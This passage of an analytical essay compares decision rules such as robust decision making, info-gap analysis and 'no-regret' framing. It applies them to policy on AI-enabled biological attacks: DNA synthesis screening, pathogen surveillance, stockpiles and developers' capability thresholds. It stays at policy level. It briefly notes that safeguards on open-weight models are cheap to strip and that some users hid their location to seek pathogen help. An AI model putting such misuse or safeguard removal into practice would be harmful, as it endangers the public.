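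With only one uncertain quantity, the choice of estimate at least doesn't affect the ranking. This changes when there are two. Suppose the committee is also unsure how much harm each measure would let through, and applies the same percentage error to that as to *p*. No measure can let through more than the full 1,000 units. At a limit of 50, the options can absorb these errors:

| Option | Only *p* uncertain, estimate 1% | Both uncertain, estimate of *p* 1% | Both uncertain, estimate of *p* 4% |
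|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 400% | 400% | 25% |
| Physical defences | 809% | 350% | 51% |
| Vetted access | 1,128% | 250% | 75% |

When both quantities are uncertain, adopting no new measures ranks first and vetted access last if the estimate is 1%, and the order reverses if it is 4%. At 1%, the analysis includes errors so large that the measures might barely work, in which case they would mainly add expense. At 4%, every option reaches the limit at much smaller errors.

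How the committee measures error matters just as much. Suppose it trusts its figures for the measures more than its estimate of *p*, and lets their percentage error grow only a tenth as fast. With an estimate of 1%, vetted access then ranks first again, at 646%, against 504% for physical defences and 400% for no new measures. The philosopher Jan Sprenger, whose paper Sniedovich was reviewing, made the same point about measuring error and complained that it is often missing from the standard literature. Sprenger thought that scientists in each field were best placed to judge whether the method suited their problem. Sniedovich considered this naive because, in his experience, even senior users did not understand the method's limits.

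Info-gap analysis seems most useful when one quantity dominates the decision and the limit on what is tolerable has a real-world basis. Neither is clearly true here, so its answer should be presented with results for several estimates and several ways of measuring error.

### The steps of Robust Decision Making

RDM tests policies in many simulated futures rather than relying on one estimate. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it around 2000. It grew partly out of scenario planning, in which managers typically discuss two or three stories about the future, and partly out of a method for finding which assumptions, if false, would cause a plan to fail.

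Mogensen and Thorstad explain RDM through a study by David Robalino and Lempert from 2000. It asked whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. The steps were roughly as follows:

1. **Build a model.** The researchers simulated a varied population of energy users, whose decisions affected the economy and one another's later choices.
2. **List the policies.** They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination.
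3. **Set a plausible range for each input.** Some inputs had a firm value, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation. Others had only a range.
4. **Generate futures.** There were too many combinations of inputs to test, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent them.
5. **Simplify.** The researchers varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and held the others at their average values.
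6. **Run each policy in each future.** They recorded its regret.
7. **Find the conditions under which each policy succeeds or fails.** The combination could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and the technologies also either became more productive at scale or taught people something when they adopted them.
8. **Look for counterexamples.** Because the simulated futures are only a sample, the analysts search the full range for cases that upset the conclusion, revise the policies or the futures, and repeat.

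Robalino and Lempert also mapped how the choice depended on two probabilities, the chance of severe climate damage and the chance that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions. They favoured the combination when both were at least moderate. This resembles the use of break-even probabilities, but with two instead of one.

Lempert and colleagues say that RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for the decision maker to consider, rather than determining the best strategy. However, they recommend robustness and satisficing as standards for choosing under deep uncertainty. They define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, and apparently leave the user to decide how small the regret must be.

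A simple version works on the four options. Suppose vetted access might let through much more or less harm than 285 units. It stays within a limit of 50 as long as *p* multiplied by the harm let through is no more than 35. If *p* is 10%, it can let through up to 350 units. If vetted access stopped nothing because attackers could use an equally good open-weight model, *p* could be no higher than 3.5%. So vetted access exceeds the limit when an attacker is fairly likely and the restrictions are easy to get around.

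Once analysts know when a policy fails, they can look for ways to repair it. If physical defences fail independently of vetted access, adding them costs 5 more and stops about half of what vetted access lets through. At a *p* of 10%, the combination stays within the limit even if vetted access alone would let through up to 606 units. Info-gap analysis could give the same figures, but RDM's main advantage seems to be that its procedure includes the search for weaknesses and repairs.

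### How the choice of futures acts as a hidden probability

Analysts often want to say in what share of futures a policy succeeds, so they must decide which futures to include. Two natural choices are to spread *p* evenly between 0% and 10%, or to spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%, which puts as many futures between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 1% and 10%. The table shows the share of futures in which each option's expected loss stays within the limit.

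| Option | Limit of 20, even spread | Limit of 20, logarithmic spread | Limit of 50, even spread | Limit of 50, logarithmic spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 20% | 77% | 50% | 90% |
| Physical defences | 30% | 83% | 91% | 99% |
| Vetted access | 18% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Withholding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Physical defences again come first at a limit of 20 and vetted access at 50. The order is the same under both spreads because each option succeeds at every probability up to some ceiling, so the option with the highest ceiling comes first however the futures are distributed. But the share of futures in which an option succeeds differs greatly between the spreads. If the committee requires success in at least 80% of futures with a limit of 20, physical defences pass under the logarithmic spread but no option passes under the even one. At a limit of 50, the option of taking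 no new measures passes only under the logarithmic spread.

The ranking of the options can also change if they are judged by whether their regret is small, as Lempert and colleagues recommend. Suppose an option succeeds if its expected loss is within 5 units of the best option's at the same *p*.

| Option | Values of *p* at which it succeeds | Share of futures, even spread | Share of futures, logarithmic spread |
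|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | Up to 2.0% | 20% | 77% |
| Physical defences | Up to 7.1% | 71% | 95% |
| Vetted access | From 2.4% to 10% | 76% | 21% |
| Withholding | None | 0% | 0% |

Vetted access is now the most robust option under the even spread and the worst of the three serious candidates under the logarithmic one. The ranking changed only because an analyst changed the spread, a setting that most readers of the report would never see, and not because anyone had changed their mind about an attacker.

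This is one of Mogensen and Thorstad's two challenges to robust satisficing. The method appeals to people who think nobody can justify a single set of probabilities. But to say that one policy succeeds in more futures than another, an analyst needs a way to measure "more", and that measure behaves much like a probability. Leonard Savage objected long ago to such second-level probabilities, because anyone who assigns probabilities to different values of *p* can average them into an ordinary probability. The average is 5% for the even spread and about 1.4% for the logarithmic one. Vetted access has the lowest expected loss at 5%, and physical defences have the lowest at 1.4%. A committee that uses the even spread may therefore be relying on a probability of 5% that none of its members would defend.

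Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer, which draws on some philosophers' view that when evidence is poor, even a perfectly rational person would hold a range of probabilities, none of them uniquely correct. Measuring part of that range would then be different from estimating the chance that the correct value lies there. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because RDM's developers often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist. The answer is weaker still when the futures are complete descriptions of the world, because exactly one of those will turn out to be true.

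Analysts can avoid much of the problem by not counting futures. Under any spread, physical defences come within 5 units of the best option whenever *p* is below 7.1%. RDM's search for the conditions of failure produces thresholds like this, and a committee can then debate whether *p* could exceed 7.1%. That debate brings back some judgement about probability, but everyone can see where it enters.

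### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust option should be merely satisfactory in most futures rather than the best in most futures. Martin Starr similarly proposed in 1966 to consider every possible assignment of probabilities, treat them all equally, and pick the option that is best under the largest number of them. Lempert has cited Starr's rule as an inspiration for robust satisficing, although it doesn't use a satisfactory level.

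They answer with an analogy to voting, in which each probability in the range is like a voter. Starr's rule resembles an ordinary election, in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Ordinary elections are vulnerable to vote-splitting. If 60% of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone, the combination wins. But if there are two versions of the combination and its supporters split equally between them, the tax alone wins.

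The same thing can happen with the four options. With *p* spread evenly from 0% to 10%, vetted access is the best option in 52% of futures, physical defences in 38% and no new measures in 10%. If we add a second version of vetted access that costs 16 and lets through 271 units of harm, the original is best in 24% of futures and the new version in 29%. Physical defences, still at 38%, are then the best option in the most futures. A loss limit of 50 avoids this, because both versions of vetted access stay within it in every future.

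The limit has to be a fixed amount. Defining "good enough" by regret brings back the problem from the last section, that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision makers don't want to look foolish afterwards for passing over a better alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight, and they add another reason to prefer a fixed limit for catastrophic risks. If runaway warming that nobody could have stopped made the planet uninhabitable, the regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. Likewise, a pandemic that killed millions would be just as terrible even if every available policy would have failed.

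A fixed limit ignores how far a result is from it. At a *p* of 10%, physical defences have an expected loss of 54.5 and taking no new measures has an expected loss of 100, but a limit of 50 rejects both without distinguishing between them. The rule also may not single out one option. If a committee puts *p* between 0.1% and 5%, three of the four options meet a limit of 50 across that whole range, and the committee has to choose among them in some other way. Mogensen and Thorstad accept this, and suggest treating robust satisficing as a test that an option must pass, then using other grounds, such as dominance, to choose among the options that do.

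They also concede that approval voting, though better than naming one favourite, may not be the best voting method. Nobody has shown that robust satisficing leads to better decisions over the long term. Studies of RDM have looked at how people use and perceive its tools, since the policies it is meant for take decades to play out. For now, the case for it depends mostly on whether its reasoning seems sensible.

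### What RAND means by a "robust" biosecurity strategy

Since RDM comes from RAND, a reader might expect RAND's advice on AI-enabled biological risk to use it. In August, RAND (2026) announced a strategy consisting of nine measures, which RAND's Sella Nevo described as "designed to be robust across a range of future possibilities". The measures fall into four groups:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and vetted access to sensitive systems.
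- One expands the screening of materials that could go into a weapon, and of the customers who order them.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments.
- Three aim to deter attackers, through early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and a rapid response to outbreaks.

RAND's summary of the study, which appears in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, also calls the strategy "robust". According to the summary, the researchers assessed what different kinds of attacker could do at each stage of developing a weapon, then examined how each measure would make the main stages harder. Neither the announcement nor the summary mentions simulated futures, regret or a loss limit. Unless the full report contains such an analysis, RAND used "robust" in its everyday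 sense.

The reasoning does resemble the later steps of RDM, which look for conditions under which a strategy fails. RAND identified such conditions for parts of its strategy, although it seems to have done so by expert judgement. It found that blocking access to materials or information might stop a lone attacker with few resources, while a state could get round such barriers and is more likely to respond to deterrence. It also found that several measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone, and that some will take years to build.

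Using several layers of protection also has a reasonable argument behind it. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), lead author Steph Guerra says one must assume that people will get around any single measure. Her team found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was cheap and easy, so a strategy that depended on those safeguards alone would be fragile. As with combining physical defences and vetted access, the benefit of adding layers depends largely on whether the same attackers could beat all of them. Nine measures that each stopped 30% of attackers would together stop 96% if they failed independently, but only 30% if they all failed against the same people. A full RDM analysis would test a range of assumptions between these two cases.

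Such an analysis would also have to include a policy's downsides. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that restricting public biological data could slow scientific progress. Guerra's answer is a tiered system in which legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive data. That might limit the slowdown, but how much is an empirical question. A policy can be robust against many kinds of attacker and still do too much harm in futures where no attacker appears.

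The study considers events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to a podcast that RAND (2026) released in October. COVID-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, and ten times that is roughly 70 million, or 28 times the central estimate in Righetti's model of lone attackers. Stakes that high can justify expensive measures even when the probability is very low. But this scale was a choice about which futures to study, so the strategy's value in smaller outbreaks, or in futures with no attack, needs separate support.

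None of this makes the nine measures a bad idea. Nobody can test the whole path to an attack, so any simulation would rely heavily on guesses. This is less of a problem for RDM than for most methods, because analysts can vary the guesses and see which ones matter.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, used "robust" in a similarly loose way in a June 2023 interview, published as *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023). He linked RAND's research on deep uncertainty to policies that would reduce AI risk even if nobody knew the details of the threat, such as better safety testing, more secure laboratories, and careful thought before releasing models that can't be recalled. In his sense, a policy is robust if it helps in many futures. Lempert's definition is more demanding, because a policy can help a little in every future and still have a large regret in most of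 them if it costs more than the help is worth.

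## Checking whether a measure is really "no-regret"

Many people would call a policy that helps in most futures "no-regret". The label appeals to those who cannot agree on a probability, because it seems to offer something they can all support without one. It has at least three meanings:

- The measure leaves nobody worse off than inaction would, whatever happens.
- The measure costs little if the threat proves unreal.
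- Other threats, such as natural pandemics, justify the measure even if nobody ever uses AI for a biological attack.

Only the first meaning of "no-regret" avoids the dispute over probabilities. The second requires a judgment about how cheap a measure must be to qualify. The third replaces the disputed probability of an AI-enabled attack with the probability of another event, usually a natural pandemic, for which there is at least a historical record.

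The table below compares physical defences with inaction. Its last row is the natural pandemic used earlier to test maximin.

| State | Loss, no new measures | Loss, physical defences | Physical defences against inaction | Regret of physical defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capable attacker | 0 | 5 | 5 worse | 5 |
| Capable attacker | 1,000 | 500 | 500 better | 250 |
| Natural pandemic | 600 | 400 | 200 better | 0 |

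With the original two states, physical defences are "no-regret" only in the second meaning. They fail the first by 5 units because they cost money even if the threat never appears, and nearly anything a government could buy would fail for the same reason. If there is an attacker, they do better than inaction but still have a regret of 250, because withholding would do better.

Adding the pandemic introduces the third meaning of "no-regret". If no attacker exists, physical defences still have a lower expected loss than inaction once the chance of a natural pandemic passes about 2.4% (5/205). But all of that benefit comes from surveillance and vaccines, since synthesis screening does nothing against a natural outbreak. Each measure needs its own check because a package can easily be labelled "no-regret" because of its best component alone.

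### Narayanan and Kapoor's four groups

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which they describe as acting before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and equitable labour markets.
2. Building the capacity for good defences and policy, for example by funding research on AI risks, requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, and hiring technical experts into government.
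3. Measures that would help however AI develops, including early warning systems, defences against identified risks, reporting of adverse events, and protection for whistleblowers.
4. Measures that help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as promoting competition through open model releases.

They call the first three groups "no regret" because those policies "will help regardless of the future of AI". They showed some care in leaving out the fourth group, since they looked for a state in which its policies do harm and found one.

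Still, helping is a weaker standard than leaving nobody worse off. A transparency rule takes up developers' staff time even if their models are harmless, and a reporting rule can lead to investigations of innocent people. Most of the examples in the second and third groups probably cost little, so they fit the second meaning. The first group fits the third meaning best, because societies face many shocks besides AI.

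The groups are also too broad to pass or fail as a whole. "Defences against identified AI risks" could cover a free piece of software or a vaccine programme costing billions. The grouping is also based on only one uncertainty, whether AI becomes superintelligent. Someone worried about biological attacks has to sort the policies again by whether a capable attacker exists, and a policy may end up in a different group.

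The authors hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on the first three groups. They may well be right, but such people could also agree on a measure that is harmful or insufficient.

### Four questions to ask of each measure

1. What does it cost if the threat is unreal?
2. How much harm does it prevent if the threat is real?
3. Is there any state in which it makes things worse?
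4. What else would the money and effort buy?

The answers to the first two questions fill in the measure's row of the decision table. The third question tests whether the table is missing a column, and the fourth tests whether it is missing a row.

### Synthesis screening

Screening is fairly cheap. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from a think tank that wants mandatory screening, says free tools can already check sequences, so the main expense is checking customers. It cites a study in which an AI-assisted check was at least as accurate as a human reviewer and cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04.

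The paper also cites a British estimate that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply annual costs of around £60 million and benefits of around £210 million. The benefits are pandemic damage avoided, so the estimate already depends on an assumed probability. If the true probability were a tenth of that, and the benefits fell in proportion, each £1 would return 35p. Someone whose own estimate was near the bottom of the forecasters' range could reasonably regret the spending.

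The protection from screening depends heavily on how many suppliers take part. IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modeled an attacker who may be deterred, find a supplier that doesn't screen, be caught, or try again. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers added almost no protection, but protection improved rapidly once coverage passed 50% to 60%. IFP's paper sets a target of 80%.

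A country that pays for half a system can therefore get far less than half the protection. The United States has about 25% of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA, and China has 33%. If every supplier outside China screened and none inside it did, coverage would be 67%, which is useful but short of the target, though some Chinese suppliers already screen voluntarily.

**Legal status.** The White House first tied screening to federal research funding in a framework of April 2024, and an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its main rules:

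- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory) from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. They must also confirm who each customer is, report any order that the screening flags, and store their records for eight years or more.
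- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later administration could revise it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to write the standards and test the screening systems, but only if it has the money.

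*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a *Science* report in which experts welcomed the policy but found other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only to new benchtop machines and does not require manufacturers to buy back the many already in use.

Only Congress can extend the duty to the whole market. Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). A narrower bipartisan bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would have NIST develop technical standards (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). In mid-November, NTI was urging Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House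 bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, as did Nobel laureates and American DNA manufacturers. Even so, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists congressional gridlock and regulatory capture among the obstacles. Hopkins also notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks American market rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty. There is already a little evidence of this. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

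A badly designed screening rule could help an attacker. IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because the lists would also reveal which ones do not. The new US policy may have this problem, since federally funded buyers have to know which suppliers are certified. Institutions that fear losing funding may also become more cautious than the rule requires, which would slow legitimate work.

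Gronvall considers screening necessary but would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. Screening is "no-regret" only in the second sense, and only if enough suppliers take part.

### Pathogen surveillance

Surveillance fits the third meaning better, because a system that finds a new virus early is useful wherever the virus came from. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, some of whom called early detection "no-regret" capacity for this reason.

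The same roundtable report describes a state of the world in which surveillance does harm. The US government's BioWatch programme, which samples city air for signs of a biological attack, has often raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes, which undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response.

When a threat is rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. Suppose 1,000 sensors each run one test a day, and one test in 100,000 gives a false positive. That produces three or four false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once a century, officials will see about 365 false alarms for every true one, and they may well ignore the true one. If they close a transport system at each alarm, the loss when there is no attacker could be much more than 5 units.

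Monitoring for ordinary disease is less exposed to this problem because real outbreaks occur often enough for staff to learn what a true signal looks like. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes current detection as too reactive, since health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. It recommends combining hospital data with wastewater testing, air sampling and genetic sequencing, and using federal money to upgrade monitoring nationwide, including in rural areas.

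The benefit also depends on what happens after detection. An extra week's warning helps a country much more if it can distribute masks, tests or vaccines in that week. Anyone choosing between more sensors and more response capacity should ask which one currently limits the benefit of the other.

### Stockpiled countermeasures

Vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective equipment cost more than screening. Under Project BioShield, the United States set aside $5.6 billion over the ten years from 2004, about $560 million a year, to buy countermeasures against biological and other weapons. Whether that is cheap depends on the size of the risk. Righetti's central estimate is that AI could add expected deaths equivalent to about $100 billion a year, in which case spending $560 million a year would pay for itself by preventing 0.6% of the loss. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, the same spending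 would have to prevent 56%.

Natural pandemics considerably strengthen the case for stockpiles, but stockpiles work only against threats that someone anticipated. A bioengineering researcher argues in War on the Rocks that near-term AI tools can modify known viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones, so defence should be built on the ability to counter known pandemic viruses. The researcher also warns that AI could help make viruses that evade existing drugs. That risk favours general-purpose equipment and the capacity to make new vaccines quickly over a stockpile of one product.

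Even a good countermeasure takes time to reach people. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even though the rollout was the fastest in history. It treats countermeasures as the long-term solution and screening as a way to gain time until they are ready.

Using a countermeasure can also do harm if the threat doesn't materialise. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. Storing the vaccine would not have caused this harm, so stockpiling a vaccine is safer than a policy of giving it at the first alarm.

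Broad support in principle doesn't guarantee funding. In August 2025 the US health department said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines are relatively quick to redesign for a new virus, and the Belfer Center wants the government to secure capacity to manufacture them at scale.

### Capability testing and incident reporting

Capability testing measures what an AI model could help someone do, and incident reporting passes on evidence of attempted misuse. Neither prevents harm until someone acts on the results, so the second question needs a different kind of answer.

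Suppose a committee thinks the probability of a capable attacker is either 0.5% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely. Without more information, its best choice is vetted access, with an expected loss of 30.0. If a test could reveal the right figure, the committee would take no new measures at 0.5%, with a loss of 5.0, and choose vetted access at 10%, with a loss of 43.5. These losses average 24.3, so the test is worth up to 5.7 units. If the two possible probabilities were 10% and 70%, the committee would choose vetted access either way, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision.

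Real tests are imperfect and often late. One participant in the roundtable said that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. An out-of-date test can do harm by reassuring people about a danger that has since grown. Publishing too much detail could also show attackers which models are most useful. The Federation of American Scientists reports a suggestion to publish general findings and share sensitive details only with selected people. It also proposes a rapid testing programme to track changes in uplift over time.

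Incident reports may give better evidence about motive than any laboratory trial can. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases cannot show how common such attempts are, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed or how many other companies saw similar ones. Standardized reports from all developers would be more informative.

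The Belfer Center says the United States has no comprehensive federal regime requiring outside audits or incident reports from AI developers. The new DNA policy, by contrast, requires screening systems to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Developers would bear most of the direct cost of a similar rule for AI, and testing competes with safeguard work for the same specialists.

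### Can cheap measures crowd out stronger ones?

The main objection to "no-regret" measures is that people agree on them because they place little burden on anyone, and they may be too weak when they are needed. For example, the AI executives who signed the open letter were supporting rules that fall mainly on another industry. Physical defences still leave 500 units of loss if there is an attacker, compared with 300 for vetted access. A government that has passed a popular screening law may also think it has dealt with the problem.

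Some of screening's backers share part of this worry. Sentinel Bio has championed screening, but in its *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because techniques for assembling genomes from short fragments have improved. They also say that more capable AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate. They are working on better methods but accept that they may one day have to give screening a lower priority.

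The table can be used to work out when the risk of crowding-out would justify rejecting physical defences. Suppose that adopting them would rule out vetted access, and that a government that rejected them would adopt either vetted access or nothing. If the probability of an attacker is 10%, the expected losses are 54.5 for physical defences, 43.5 for vetted access and 100 for nothing. Holding out for vetted access then gives a lower expected loss only if the chance of getting it is above about 81%. Even if an attacker certainly exists, that chance has to be above 71%. Few stalled policies are that likely to be adopted, so the risk of crowding-out is usually a poor reason to reject a cheap measure, and a better reason to keep arguing for the stronger one after the cheap one is adopted.

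### Why physical steps remain the bottleneck

Supporters of physical defences also dispute the claim that these defences are weak. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that measures that work against existing bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against AI-enabled bioterrorism. According to the War on the Rocks article, this is because every conceivable route to releasing an AI-designed virus still requires a trained technician. Synthetic DNA is also the only material needed that indicates a particular type of virus, since laboratories everywhere use the others for ordinary work. IFP and its partners assessed more than 200 other possible points of intervention and found none as promising as synthetic DNA.

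Suppose an attack requires a planning stage with a 20% chance of success and a physical stage with a 5% chance, so its overall chance of success is 1%. A safeguard that halves the physical chance reduces the overall chance to 0.5%. If AI raises the planning chance to 80%, the overall chance becomes 4% without the safeguard and 2% with it. The safeguard now removes two percentage points of risk instead of half a point, so it becomes more valuable as AI improves, provided AI doesn't also help attackers get around it.

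But the remaining risk of 2% is twice what it was before AI improved, when there was no safeguard. The bottleneck argument is a good reason to put physical defences first, but it doesn't show that they are enough.

The bottleneck also may not last. The Belfer Center thinks the physical barriers still matter but are weakening. According to the War on the Rocks article, tens of thousands of workers already have the necessary hands-on skills, and automated laboratories are likely to become more common in the 2030s, which would weaken the argument that every attack needs a trained technician. The new US screening policy calls for a review at least every four years. NTI wants the rules under any new law reviewed every two years, which seems closer to how quickly the assumption of a bottleneck could fail.

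## Identifying the decision rule behind each camp's position

People who argue about AI-enabled biological risk rarely name the decision rule they use, and some may not have one in mind. A reader can often infer it from what they count and what would change their minds. The policy they recommend is a poor clue, because different rules can lead to the same policy. In the four-option table, vetted access is the best option under minimax regret, under info-gap analysis with a limit of 50, and under expected loss for anyone who puts the probability of a capable attacker between 4.8% and 79%.

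### Four tests for an argument

1. Would the conclusion change if the probability fell tenfold?
2. Does the author count the losses of restriction?
3. Does the author compare each option with the best one in each state?
4. Does the author name a tolerable loss?

Someone who followed each rule consistently would give these answers:

| Rule | Tenfold fall changes the conclusion? | Counts losses of restriction? | Compares with the best option in each state? | Names a tolerable loss? |
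|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Yes, if the fall crosses a break-even point | Yes | No | No |
| Maximin | No | Only as part of an option's worst case | No | No |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Info-gap analysis | Often not | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strict "no-regret" | No | Yes | No, only with inaction | No |

The first test can mislead because someone whose conclusion survives one tenfold cut in probability may still be minimising expected loss. Cutting the probability of a capable attacker from 10% to 1% changes the option with the lowest expected loss from vetted access to physical defences, but cutting it from 50% to 5% leaves vetted access with the lowest. Further cuts fix this, because someone who would recommend the same costly measure at one in a billion is not weighing probabilities.

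For people who recommend doing little, the test should be how far the probability would have to rise before they changed their policy. Lowering it reveals nothing about their decision rule, because a sceptic who already puts it at 0.005% would not change policy if it fell further.

Most texts give a clear result on only two or three of the tests, and they were written to persuade people, not to set out a decision procedure. An inferred rule is a guess that the author might reject, so each guess below comes with an alternative.

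### Developers who "cannot rule out" serious uplift

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires these protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not established that the model is far enough below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

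OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classed it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry while conceding that there was no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Outside experts thought the system could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but they found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together carry a model over the threshold. It repeated the classification, in nearly the same words, for GPT-5. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the company for acting without definitive evidence.

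Maximin picks withholding in the original table, but neither company withheld its model. The phrase "we cannot rule it out" still sounds like maximin if taken literally, since a mere possibility is enough to require action.

The most likely explanation is that the phrase governs only the first of two decisions, whether to act, by putting the burden of proof on anyone who thinks safeguards are unnecessary. Developers can meet that burden, as Anthropic did when it considered ASL-3 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and determined that the model did not require it. So triggering the safeguards requires some evidence of danger, but not proof.

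Both companies appear to be satisficing in the second decision, which is what to do. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 measures at extended help with building a weapon and deliberately excluded single facts that anyone can look up. It expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some false positives, and said it might remove the protections if the model proved not to need them. A strict user of maximin would have no reason to keep the measures so narrow.

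Both companies may instead be minimising expected loss without saying so. In the table, vetted access and no new measures have the same expected loss at a probability of about 2.1%. "We cannot rule it out" may be a cautious way of saying that the probability exceeds roughly that figure. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) believed that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", a view consistent with either rule.

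Commercial self-interest could also explain the preference for filters. Withholding a model costs its developer the revenue from it, while a filter costs much less, so a company that counted only its own losses would also prefer filters. The published reasons don't rule this out. Anthropic does sometimes accept delay, though. In late November 2026 it postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Amodei called the decision precautionary and said no incident had prompted it. The purpose was to improve security and alignment, with no mention of biology. Six weeks is also a small loss compared with withholding a finished model permanently.

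### Two biological thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 system cards

By 2026 Anthropic had two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

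Anthropic's June system card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model passed the first threshold, so it treated the threshold as reached. It concluded that the model fell short of the second threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

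Anthropic treated the model as dangerous because of doubt about the first threshold, but concluded that the model had not crossed the second despite some doubt there too. If "cannot rule out" were a general rule, Anthropic would presumably have treated both thresholds as reached, since it also thought the model might now replace world-class experts in a few areas.

The finding made less practical difference than it seems, because Anthropic still added filters on advanced biology to Fable 5 and set up a programme to give vetted users access to the unfiltered capabilities of Mythos 5. According to the same card, whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less to the overall assessment when the company already has the mitigations to keep the risk low. Anthropic seems to choose safeguards by judging how much risk remains, and to use the thresholds as a rough guide to when that judgement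 is needed.

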